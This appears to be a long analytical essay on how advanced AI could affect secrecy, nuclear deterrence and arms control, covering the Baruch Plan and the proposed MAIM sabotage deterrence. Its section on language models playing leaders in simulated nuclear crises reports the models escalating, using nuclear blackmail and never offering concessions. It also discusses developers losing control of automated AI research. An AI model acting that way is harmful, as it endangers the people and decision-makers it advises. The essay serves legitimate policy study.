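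The article's two examples of surprise support its conclusion only weakly. DeepSeek had published much of what outsiders needed to know, and American officials had expected a Soviet satellite for years before Sputnik. A better reason to accept the conclusion is that an advance in AI is harder to recognize than an atomic explosion, which is a single physical event, and everyone agrees on what counts as one. Training an AI model is a computation, and the building looks the same from above whether the resulting model is ordinary or extraordinary. The scores for Astra and Sol suggest that even the developer might not know at first which it has.

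The Soviet bomb programme was also harder to monitor than the comparison with 1949 suggests. The filters gave no warning of the test, and CIA analysts misjudged most of the mining and reactor building that led up to it. A rival today can probably see more of an AI programme's physical facilities than the Americans saw of the Soviet programme's, but it is less likely to learn that the AI programme has succeeded.

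A superintelligence would presumably also have visible effects once its owner used it, such as new weapons or a run of unexplained cyberattacks. A rival would then learn of it about as late as the Americans learned of the Soviet bomb. This might be too late. The Soviets needed years to build a large force after their first bomb, but an AI that could run on existing chips might spread through a country's data centres in days.

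### What gets out anyway

AI companies release much more than nuclear laboratories did, including open-weight models and many of their methods. If they stopped publishing, rival states might learn something from that too. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals no longer carried papers on fission, guessed that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin about it.

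Other information gets out against the company's wishes. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which Liang described in unusual detail DeepSeek's computing infrastructure, its training methods and the quality of Huawei's AI systems. Such a leak still needs checking, since even an honest founder can be wrong about another company's hardware. Researchers who change employers also take what they know with them. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with two Chinese companies.

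Theft could also reveal more than it did in the 1940s, when spies could give Moscow the design of a bomb but not the plutonium. A spy who copied a model's trained parameters would have the model itself, and his government could test it, though perhaps without the right software and tools around it. But the stolen copy would show only what the rival could do on the day of the theft, and models improve within months.

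### Evidence by design

A state might also agree to produce evidence that its rival could trust. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose sealing each advanced AI chip in a tamper-resistant case with a second processor, which could certify what the chip had done, for example that it had not taken part in a very large training run. A rival could check this without entering the building that housed the chip, which would reduce the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

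The rival would also need to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two hostile blocs could each supply a processor built to the same specification, with the device locking itself if the two gave different results. Inspectors would take apart some finished devices. Examining one in every thousand at random would give them a 63 per cent chance of examining at least one compromised device if a cheat had tampered with 1,000, but less than a 10 per cent chance if he had tampered with only 100. The inspections would therefore be much better at exposing a large secret training programme than at exposing the theft of one model, because a thief might need only one compromised device.

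Aarne and Petrie accept that hidden weaknesses would be hard to rule out, especially in the physical casing. Governments would also have to track powerful chips made without the device, and the smuggling estimates show how difficult that can be. The scheme would still rely on intelligence agencies to look for secret factories and stockpiles.

A simpler approach is to let outsiders into AI companies. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used them, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to this. ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised to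 match the commitment. From 2028, an Illinois law will also require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

So far these arrangements depend heavily on the companies. OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about Sol that relied on non-public information. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A foreign government would have more reason for doubt. Officials in Beijing, for example, could not easily tell whether an American evaluator had seen everything, and American companies would be reluctant to admit a Chinese evaluator, who might learn how to copy their models.

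### AI as a way to find secrets and keep them

AI may also change how well states can keep secrets of any kind. In their paper for OpenAI, Pruet and colleagues think it could both shorten the time for which secrets last and make a rival's secrets harder to discover. A model might infer protected facts from unprotected ones, and a state could run that model in a small data centre that its rival cannot see into.

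They distinguish social secrets, such as what a cabinet said about its war plans, from technological secrets, which are facts about the physical world that a clever enough outsider could discover. For social secrets, they cite research that uses statistical methods and AI to draw strong inferences about human behaviour, and they report that AI now forecasts world events about as accurately as experts do. In the extreme, they suggest, a model might closely approximate a private discussion that nobody had leaked. But while events soon show whether a forecast was right, a government could rarely check a reconstructed cabinet meeting, and might act confidently on a wrong one.

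The evidence on technological secrets is older and stronger. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography in the early 1970s and kept it secret, but academics in America had independently published the same ideas by 1977. In the mid-1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists without access to secret research to design an atomic bomb. They took about three years to produce a design that experts thought would work. If people can rediscover such secrets, a sufficiently good AI should be able to as well, probably faster. OpenAI says Sol has solved long-standing problems in mathematics, which makes this more plausible. But Pruet and colleagues give no example of AI uncovering a state secret.

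Epoch AI's researchers already use AI to find permits for data centres in local government databases. Each permit is public, but together they can reveal capacity that the owner has not announced.

Some evidence also suggests that states could hide AI progress from their rivals. AI companies use models internally before the public knows what those models can do, and outsiders often can't tell who is using a data centre. Pruet and colleagues point out that scientific progress has so far needed many people and a lot of money, which made it partly visible to rivals. If AI could do the work instead, there would be fewer scientists to defect, publish or suddenly stop publishing.

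It is much less certain that AI can do the scientific work. Pruet and colleagues say that systematic research on how much AI speeds up science is still scarce. Many discoveries also have to be tested outside the data centre before they can be used, and a rival may be watching. A new way of detecting submarines needs trials at sea, and a new explosive needs a test range. A state could most plausibly conceal progress in mathematics, code-breaking and cyberattacks, where the finished product is information.

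The country with the best models could learn more about its rival while revealing less about itself. The rival would then have to guess what the leader had discovered, including whether it had found a way to locate the rival's forces. Past messages could also be exposed. The United States keeps some information secret for 50 or 75 years and its nuclear weapon designs indefinitely, but a rival can copy encrypted messages now and store them until it learns how to read them. Better encryption would protect only the messages sent after a government adopts it.

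## Could AI undermine nuclear deterrence?

The most dangerous secret a country leading in AI could have is probably a way to find its rival's nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on enough of them surviving an attack.

Nuclear powers protect their missiles by fortifying or hiding them. Some missiles sit in silos, underground tubes with thick concrete walls and a heavy lid. An enemy can find a silo easily but has to land a warhead very close to destroy it. Other missiles travel on trucks, which can leave their base in a crisis and keep moving, or on submarines, which stay underwater for months at a time, where cameras and radar can't see them. Trucks and submarines have little protection except that the enemy doesn't know where they are, so they would lose the most protection if AI made searching easier.

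### Chyba's three tests

Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, proposes three tests for judging whether a new technology threatens nuclear deterrence. The first is how quickly it advances and spreads, and whether rivals can see it happening. AI does badly on this test because a government's advances may stay hidden until it uses them, or even afterwards. By contrast, a country can't develop a missile defence without tests that its rivals can watch. Chyba expects a state that can't see its rival's progress to assume the worst. Fast diffusion may, however, reduce the benefit of being first.

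The second test concerns deterrence and defence. Chyba asks whether an attack with the technology could be bad enough to provoke a nuclear response, whether the victim could identify the attacker, and whether the available defences would calm a rival or alarm it. He also asks whether other uses of the technology could look like preparations for a first strike. For example, a country that finds an intruder in its nuclear command network can't easily tell whether the intruder is there to spy or to disable the network.

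The third test is how the technology affects decisions in a crisis. It might make striking first more attractive or leave leaders less time to think. It might also create a system so complicated and fast that people can't step in when something goes wrong.

The answers depend partly on how a country deploys the technology. Chyba gives the example of a missile with several warheads that can each hit a different target. If the missile is in a vulnerable silo, an enemy has a strong incentive to attack it, because one or two enemy warheads can destroy all of the missile's warheads. The incentive is much weaker if the missile is on a submarine that nobody can find.

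### Accuracy against silos

Lieber and Press (2017) argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology was undermining states' ability to hide and protect their nuclear arsenals. An abstract for a physics meeting, with the same title, attributes this to advances rooted in the computer revolution. More accurate weapons have made hardening less useful, and better remote sensing has made concealment harder.

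A standard formula shows why accuracy matters so much for silos. If a warhead destroys any silo within a distance R, and half of all warheads land within a distance C of their target, the chance that one warhead destroys the silo is

1 − (½)^((R/C)²).

Suppose R is 200 metres and an attacker fires two warheads at each of 100 silos.

| Half of warheads land within | Chance that one warhead destroys a silo | Silos left after two warheads each |
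|---|---|---|
| 400 metres | 16% | 71 |
| 200 metres | 50% | 25 |
| 100 metres | 94% | Fewer than 1 |

Halving a warhead's typical miss distance, C, helps the attacker as much as firing four times as many warheads. Getting the same benefit by doubling the lethal radius, R, would take a bomb about eight times as powerful. Chyba thinks a first strike could plausibly destroy most missiles in silos, since a large warhead that lands within 100 metres can destroy a silo however much it is hardened.

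These figures assume that every warhead works. If one in ten fails, two or three silos survive even in the last row, and each may hold a missile that can destroy a city. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes an "optimistic" school of thought, which holds that even a vulnerable arsenal is a strong deterrent because a small chance of retaliation is enough. Lieber and Press, who are less optimistic, think growing vulnerability helps explain why nuclear powers have kept competing. They advise the United States to improve its ability to destroy enemy nuclear forces and to avoid cutting its own arsenal. Someone who wanted both sides to feel secure could start from the same facts and would recommend nearly the opposite.

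Accurate missiles don't need modern AI, so silos were already in trouble without it. AI matters more for the missiles that move.

### Finding missiles on the road

Chyba considers a system in which large numbers of satellites watch a country's whole road network and AI searches the images for missile launchers in near real time. When he wrote, Planet Labs was already photographing all the world's land every day, and Capella Space was planning hourly radar imaging, which would work through cloud. Neither would be enough, because a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel 40 kilometres between hourly images. But SpaceX was planning 12,000 communications satellites when only about 2,100 satellites in total were active. Chyba therefore thought that near-continuous coverage might be possible within twenty years, first over North Korea and later over Russia and China.

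Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that an attacker who finds a mobile launcher must still send its location to a weapon, which then takes time to arrive. Chyba cites an estimate of 14 minutes for a warhead fired by a submarine 4,000 kilometres away. In that time, a truck carrying the launcher could drive about nine kilometres. Unless the attacker can both track the truck and steer the warhead in flight, it may take several warheads to cover all the roads the truck could have taken.

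The attacker would also have to do this to every launcher at once. If a country has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each, there is still a 63 per cent chance that at least one survives. This calculation assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. In practice, one problem for the attacker, such as jammed satellites, could save many launchers, and one discovery could expose them all.

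The country under surveillance can respond with tunnels, decoys or attacks on the satellites, but some of these measures are themselves dangerous. Chyba warns that blinding a rival's satellites to protect one's missiles could look like the start of a nuclear attack. A country might also decide to launch its missiles as soon as it received warning of an attack. It might do so even if its rival's surveillance worked badly, because it couldn't be sure of that.

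### Finding submarines

Submarines are harder to find than trucks because seawater blocks radar and most radio signals. Horowitz describes how a country might place sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to detect passing submarines. AI could help by picking out a faint signal from background noise or combining evidence from different kinds of sensor. He doubts that this would make submarines easy to find throughout the oceans. Underwater drones are small, with limited power and communications, and a useful network would need very many sensors. Progress would therefore depend on batteries and electronics as well as AI.

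AI might speed up some of that progress. Pruet and colleagues mention research that uses AI to look for materials that superconduct at higher temperatures. Such materials could make very sensitive magnetic sensors practical outside a laboratory, and these might detect a submarine's metal hull. No one has confirmed a breakthrough.

Pruet and colleagues also imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. Ten years would then bring a century of progress, so by 2040 sensors would be as good as planners had expected them to be in 2130. The last of the twelve Columbia-class submarines that the US Navy plans to build would not yet have gone on its first deployment, but sensors would already be fifty years ahead of what planners had expected at the end of its life, which implies that it would retire in about 2080.

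This is a scenario rather than a forecast, and Pruet and colleagues say they avoid predicting timing. The result depends heavily on the assumed tenfold speedup. If progress were five times faster from 2030, sensors would reach the level expected for 2080 in 2040. If it were only twice as fast, they would reach it in 2055. Even the slower case would be a problem for a submarine designed to serve until 2080, because the sensors would arrive 25 years before it retired.

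A century of progress at the old rate also might not be enough to find a submarine. The scenario leaves out improvements in hiding submarines, but AI that accelerated sensor research would presumably also help engineers make submarines quieter. The searchers would still have one advantage, because a navy can replace its sensors every few years but has to keep a hull for decades.

### Decoys and doubt

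According to the article from the Modern War Institute, AI will probably speed up both hiding and finding, and neither side is likely to keep a decisive lead for long. Russia and Ukraine already use large numbers of decoys that look like real equipment to cameras, radar and heat sensors. The article suggests that AI could direct underwater drones that imitate the signature of a missile submarine, or insert fake images into a rival's satellite feed.

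A hypothetical example shows how decoys and AI might work against each other. Suppose an attacker has 200 warheads, each certain to destroy its target, and a rival has 100 mobile launchers. If the rival adds 400 convincing decoys, the attacker can hit only 200 of the 500 objects, and about 60 launchers survive. If AI then learns to tell launchers from decoys nine times in ten, it will identify 90 launchers and mistake 40 decoys for launchers. The attacker has enough warheads to hit all 130, so only ten launchers survive. The rival then needs better decoys, and neither side can be sure how good the other's AI is.

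Edward Geist, whom the article quotes, thinks a world dominated by deception seems incompatible with the usual Western idea of strategic stability, but he finds it "far from obvious what its consequences may be". Uncertainty might make a government afraid to attack or afraid of being attacked.

The example of the ten airfields can show both effects. There, firing first cut a government's losses from a hundred million people to ten million. Now suppose there is only a probability v that its own first strike would work, and that a failed strike costs it the full hundred million. Firing first pays only if the chance of an enemy attack is above

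1 − 0.9v.

The threshold rises from 10 per cent to 55 per cent if v is 0.5, and to 82 per cent if v is 0.2. Each government is therefore much more reluctant to attack when it doubts its own ability.

But neither government knows what value of v the other has in mind. If one suspects that its rival has secretly learned to see through decoys, it will expect that rival to attack with little provocation. It may then buy more missiles, spy more aggressively or prepare to launch on warning. Deception could plausibly make deliberate attacks less likely but arms races and false alarms more dangerous.

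### Warning and judgement in a crisis

A country that plans to launch on warning depends on its warning system. Horowitz thinks AI could help by recognising a launch sooner, which would give leaders more time to check the warning. But there is no large dataset of real nuclear attacks, so developers would have to train the system on simulations, and it might fail in situations they hadn't simulated. An enemy might also fool it.

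How much people should trust an alarm depends on how likely an attack is, as well as on how reliable the warning system is. Suppose a system never misses an attack and gives a false alarm once in 1,000 days. On a quiet day, when the chance of an attack is one in a million, an alarm has about a one in 1,000 chance of being real. On a day during a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack is one in a hundred, the same alarm has a 91 per cent chance of being real. If engineers make false alarms ten times rarer, that figure rises to 99 per cent. The better system will cause fewer false alarms, but the officer on duty will find each one harder to dismiss.

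People also trust machines more than they should, a tendency called automation bias. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. Those with the aid missed events it didn't report, and followed its advice even when other, completely reliable indicators contradicted it.

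Faster conventional fighting could add to the pressure if leaders feared losing before they could make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. Chyba discusses a proposal by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two scholars with the US Air Force, for an AI system with predetermined responses that would detect an attack and direct American nuclear forces faster than people could. They wanted it to protect against new Russian weapons that might leave too little warning. Chyba thinks the two countries' systems could interact and cause a serious accident.

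Language models might also influence a crisis by advising leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played opposing leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. They reasoned in sophisticated ways about commitment and escalation, but showed no sign of the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Full strategic attacks were rare but did occur. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply, and conflict accelerated when both sides' threats were highly credible. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, though some reduced the level of violence.

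Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* cites research from King's College London, apparently the same study, in which models resorted to nuclear blackmail or escalation in 95 per cent of simulated crises. That figure combines threats with much more serious acts, so it is weak evidence of how often the models would start a nuclear war. A model playing a leader also has no country to lose, and several newer models have appeared since. The absence of concessions is more worrying, because Kennedy and Khrushchev ended the Cuban missile crisis by each giving something up. An AI adviser that never suggested concessions could do harm even if a person made every decision. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to decisions about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

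### Promises of human control

The United States said in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that it would keep a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

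Presidents Trump and Xi went further in November 2026, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that they agreed neither country should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved". This covers much more than nuclear weapons, but human involvement may be a weaker requirement than human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

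Even the narrower promise leaves room for a lot of AI. Stanford researcher Herbert Lin, cited in the Modern War Institute's article, says it is often unclear whether such commitments cover assessing early warnings or recommending targets. A president with six minutes to approve a machine's recommendation has only formal control. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they can't use the same words for different levels of automation.

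Russia's position is more ambiguous. It has reportedly kept Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to allow retaliation even if an attack killed or cut off the country's leaders. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. Perimeter didn't use AI, and experts disagree about how it worked. Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone.

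Pravda.Ru reports that Russia, China and the United States discussed human control at a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. It also says that no nuclear-armed state supported a UN General Assembly resolution of December 2025 calling for exclusive human control of nuclear command systems. If so, these governments may be more willing to promise restraint in language they write themselves than to accept language written by others.

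### Horowitz's argument about confidence

Horowitz, who worked on emerging technologies at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, thinks the choice to automate will depend mainly on how secure a country feels. A government confident that it could retaliate after any attack has little to gain from an unreliable machine that might start a war by accident, but one that fears losing its leaders or its missiles in the first few minutes may accept that risk. He therefore expects countries such as North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted by automation than the United States.

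He adds that trust in a technology usually changes over time. At first people expect too much of it, so automation bias is most dangerous then. After some failures they may trust it too little, like the Union generals in the American Civil War who preferred muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loaders. With experience, their expectations come closer to what the technology can do. By this account, AI in nuclear systems should be most dangerous early on, if governments are enthusiastic enough to use it before it is reliable.

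Some evidence fits the argument. In 2022 North Korea announced that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system, though officers with standing orders, rather than a computer, might launch it. American officials have sounded unenthusiastic about giving AI a central role in nuclear decisions. But Horowitz accepts that there is too little evidence about AI in nuclear forces to support even a weak empirical claim.

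Russia is a difficult case for Horowitz's argument that countries with less secure nuclear forces are more likely to automate them. It has a large arsenal with missiles in silos, on trucks and on submarines, yet it has shown more interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons than any other country. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's weakness in conventional forces, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. He also thinks autocrats may like automation because machines don't disobey orders. Both explanations are reasonable, but each one makes it harder to say what would disprove the argument. The clearest evidence against it would be a country with secure nuclear forces and a strong conventional army handing launch decisions to a machine, or several insecure countries refusing to automate for many years.

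Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, argues that the smaller conflicts predicted by the paradox might escalate in ways nobody intended. He illustrates this with two fictional crises over Taiwan, in which AI-enabled weapons help turn a limited fight between the United States and China into a nuclear one. Fictional scenarios can show that such escalation is possible but not that it is likely. Still, Horowitz's argument doesn't remove this danger, because a country could keep AI away from its nuclear weapons and use it everywhere else.

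AI could also change the confidence that Horowitz's argument depends on. If a country came to believe, even wrongly, that its rival could track its submarines, it would have a new reason to automate its response, and would be doing so while the technology was still unfamiliar.

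## Can the methods that restrained nuclear rivals restrain a race for AI?

A country that fears a rival's AI could automate its own forces or try to limit what both sides build. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. In 1946 they discussed putting the whole technology under an international authority. Later each relied on the threat of retaliation, and from 1963 they also negotiated limits. Writers on AI have proposed versions of all three methods.

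### A plan to own the world's uranium

In January 1946 the US secretary of state, James Byrnes, set up a committee under his deputy Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, a former head of a public power authority, to study how the world might control atomic energy. Robert Oppenheimer led its consultants. Their report, finished in March, was the most detailed American plan of the period, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021).

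The consultants thought inspection alone would fail. A reactor that makes electricity can also make material for bombs, so an inspector would have to judge what its owner intended. They proposed that a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, own all uranium mines and refineries and carry out every activity that could lead to a bomb. Countries could still run power stations, using fuel that the authority had "denatured" to make it useless for weapons. This isn't possible, but experts at the time believed it was. A country that opened its own uranium mine would then be breaking the rules whatever it said the mine was for.

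The plan also prepared for its own collapse. The authority would spread its plants among several countries in a "strategic balance", so that if governments seized the plants on their territory, none would gain a large advantage over the others. According to an account from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to represent the United States in the negotiations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and revised it. In his version, violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and the great powers would lose their UN Security Council veto on atomic matters. The plan also began with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose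 "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005).

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and, within three months, destroy any they had. The veto would stay, and each country would punish violations under its own laws. Only the United States had any bombs. That December, ten countries voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

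### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The order of the steps was a serious obstacle. The plan asked the Soviet Union to reveal its scientific progress and its uranium resources before the United States decided whether to continue. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, complained that American ignorance of these two things was the only bargaining power the Soviet Union had.

Suppose completing the American plan is worth 10 to the Soviets, but they lose 6 if they reveal their mines and laboratories and the Americans then back out. They should join only if they think the Americans are more than 37.5 per cent likely to finish. If they risk losing only 1 on the first disclosure, a likelihood just above 9 per cent is enough, and the Americans can earn some trust before the next step. But a government can't reveal the location of a uranium mine a little at a time. The Americans had the same difficulty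 with Gromyko's plan, which asked them to give up their bombs before they knew what the Soviets were building.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had several causes, any of which might have been enough on its own. Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb after August 1945 and opposed foreign inspections. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, so they had little fear of an arms race. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security also applied, because inspections thorough enough to satisfy the Americans would have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb.

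Baruch's own mistakes probably mattered less. He made the veto his main issue, although Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought it hardly mattered. If a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war whether or not the Security Council agreed. After telling the public that the veto was essential, Baruch found it hard to compromise. But a better negotiator would still have had to deal with Stalin. Zaidi and Dafoe think much larger changes might have saved the plan, such as equal military strength or Stalin's death in 1945. They also warn that this is a single case, so what officials believed at the time is better evidence than the outcome.

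Boudreaux and colleagues conclude in a 2025 report, which Hatz summarises, that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to secure American dominance. For AI, they draw the lesson that a rival won't regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Fairness alone would probably not have won Stalin over, but the lesson is still useful. In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic urged American policymakers "to lock in a 12-24 month lead". Chinese officials who read that could reasonably suspect that an American proposal for international control had the same purpose.

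An international authority for AI would presumably have to control chips, which are the nearest equivalent to uranium. The atomic plants of 1946 had almost no civilian customers, while AI companies use their data centres for ordinary business. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) assumes that four American companies alone will invest $4 trillion to $9 trillion over five years. Taking over their data centres and chips would be much harder than transferring a few government laboratories.

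Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the bomb had also just destroyed two cities at the end of a terrible war, which made people take radical proposals seriously. AI has done nothing comparable. But they think today's great powers know more about each other and have less opposed economic systems. Hatz reports that Emery-Xu and colleagues revived the idea of international control in 2024, arguing that new technologies may need institutions on that scale. The idea has little official support in Washington. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump said the United States opposed global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

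### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Deterrence doesn't require an international authority. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage will stop any country from trying to dominate the world with AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War balance in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

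The argument begins with the possibility that a superintelligence could find a rival's submarines or invent a missile defence that worked, ending the rival's ability to retaliate. Such an AI could arrive quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does excellent research at 100 times human speed, designing the next generation of AI without human help. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, it would fit a decade of AI development into a year. They think the country running this process would probably lose control of it.

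If the leading country keeps control of its superintelligence, it can dictate terms to its rivals, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that rivals will therefore try to disable a superintelligence project before it is complete.

*Superintelligence Strategy* lists the ways a state could stop a rival's AI project, in order of severity. Spies would first find out what the project is doing. Insiders or hackers could then quietly spoil the training of a model, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If that failed, the state could openly attack the computers that run a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

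The leading country would struggle to protect its AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues say that nothing can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. A government that understands this should expect to lose its project and decide not to start it. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the position of the major AI powers.

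"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that governments would have to work to maintain deterrence based on the threat of sabotage. It recommends that they make it common knowledge that they are ready to sabotage rival AI projects, and that they agree not to fortify data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences. It also recommends building data centres far from cities.

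### How certain would sabotage have to be?

Unlike MAD, which threatens a country with destruction if it uses its nuclear weapons, MAIM mainly threatens a country with the loss of an AI project if it pursues one.

Suppose a successful bid for dominance is worth G to a country and a sabotaged bid costs it L. If m is the chance that its rivals detect the project and stop it in time, the country is deterred only when

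m > G ÷ (G + L).

In the nuclear case, the loss from retaliation is enormous. If it is nine times the gain from attacking, a 10 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack. But if AI dominance is worth nine times as much as the data centres lost to sabotage, rivals need more than a 90 per cent chance of stopping the project to deter it. A 95 per cent chance of detecting the project and a 90 per cent chance of then stopping it give only about an 86 per cent chance overall, which is not enough. The more valuable Hendrycks and colleagues expect superintelligence to be, the more reliable the sabotage has to be.

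Threatening other targets would increase L, but it would also make the threat more dangerous to carry out and therefore less believable, especially against a nuclear power.

States would also have to decide when to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues say a state can expect to lose its project if "any rival" thinks it an unacceptable risk, which in practice lets the most nervous government set the limit. They would draw the line at AI research that runs entirely without people and leave alone data centres that only serve customers. The distinction is sensible, but satellites can't detect it, and METR's widely varying estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that even outsiders with access to a model may disagree about how advanced it is. Hendrycks and colleagues would address this by using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. They suggest that an AI could eventually inspect a site and report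 only whether it was following the rules, without revealing how its models worked, though they accept that this is speculative.

Dispersed computing would also make an AI project harder to stop by attacking data centres. A very large data centre is easy to find, but a developer could divide its work among many sites or copy a finished model to them before the attack. Destroying buildings after that would only reduce the number of copies the developer could run. Hackers and informers might still reach a dispersed project through its staff, since Hendrycks and colleagues think staff phones and messages are easy to break into. This is a good reply for a company with ordinary office security, but a weaker one for a secret government project, the kind a rival would fear most.

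Escalation is probably the most serious danger. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to become better at cyberattacks so that they don't need to bomb anything. They note that training often goes wrong by itself, which makes sabotage easy to conceal. But a developer that blames a failed training run on a software bug will try again. To deter it, the saboteur must reveal what it did, which helps the victim fix the weakness and gives it a reason to retaliate.

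There is little historical evidence that such threats stop a determined country from building a weapon. Some Americans proposed attacking the Soviet bomb programme in the 1940s, and the US government seriously considered disabling China's in the early 1960s. The United States did neither, and both countries got the bomb. Israel and the United States did attack Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, but only after Iran had kept enriching uranium through years of sabotage. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to respond with. Hendrycks and colleagues are probably right that a visible bid for superintelligence would frighten rivals into considering sabotage. It is much less certain that the prospect of sabotage would stop the bid, and if it didn't, MAIM would amount to a plan for preventive attack.

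### Why limits on nuclear weapons came late

The first important limits came well after both superpowers had the bomb. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where a rival could detect them from a distance. It allowed underground tests because the two governments couldn't agree on inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) followed in 1968, and the SALT I agreements on missile launchers and missile defences in 1972.

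While one country is far ahead, a freeze leaves the other permanently behind. The weaker side therefore wants to catch up first, and the stronger side hopes to stay ahead without making concessions. But once each can destroy the other, more weapons add little to either side's security, and both can save money by stopping. Ferguson says the Soviets were not ready to discuss limits until they had caught up in long-range nuclear forces. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading.

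The dates fit this explanation only roughly. The United States was still far ahead when the test ban was signed in 1963, so equal numbers can't have been necessary for every agreement. The test ban depended mainly on both governments being able to detect cheating and neither losing much by complying. Equality mattered more for SALT I, which limited the size of both countries' forces.

These treaties also protected the superpowers' position against other countries. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) quotes the scholar Hedley Bull, who observed at the time that the treaties served a joint interest in maintaining "the existing distribution of power". Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted international inspections of their civilian nuclear plants, while those that already had them kept them. China did not join until 1992, and the Quincy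 Institute notes that it usually stayed out of arms control agreements. The superpowers could limit their arsenals without China because its own was then small.

A treaty can therefore preserve a lead if the countries that must sign it are the ones ahead. So an agreement between the United States and China to keep dangerous AI from others is more plausible than one that keeps China behind the United States.

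### Ferguson's case for détente

Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, made such a proposal in June 2026. He wants the two countries to use their joint dominance of advanced AI to stop others from acquiring models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. Europe can offer little competition. By his account, the best model from its only real AI company, Mistral of France, ranked 114th on a public leaderboard.

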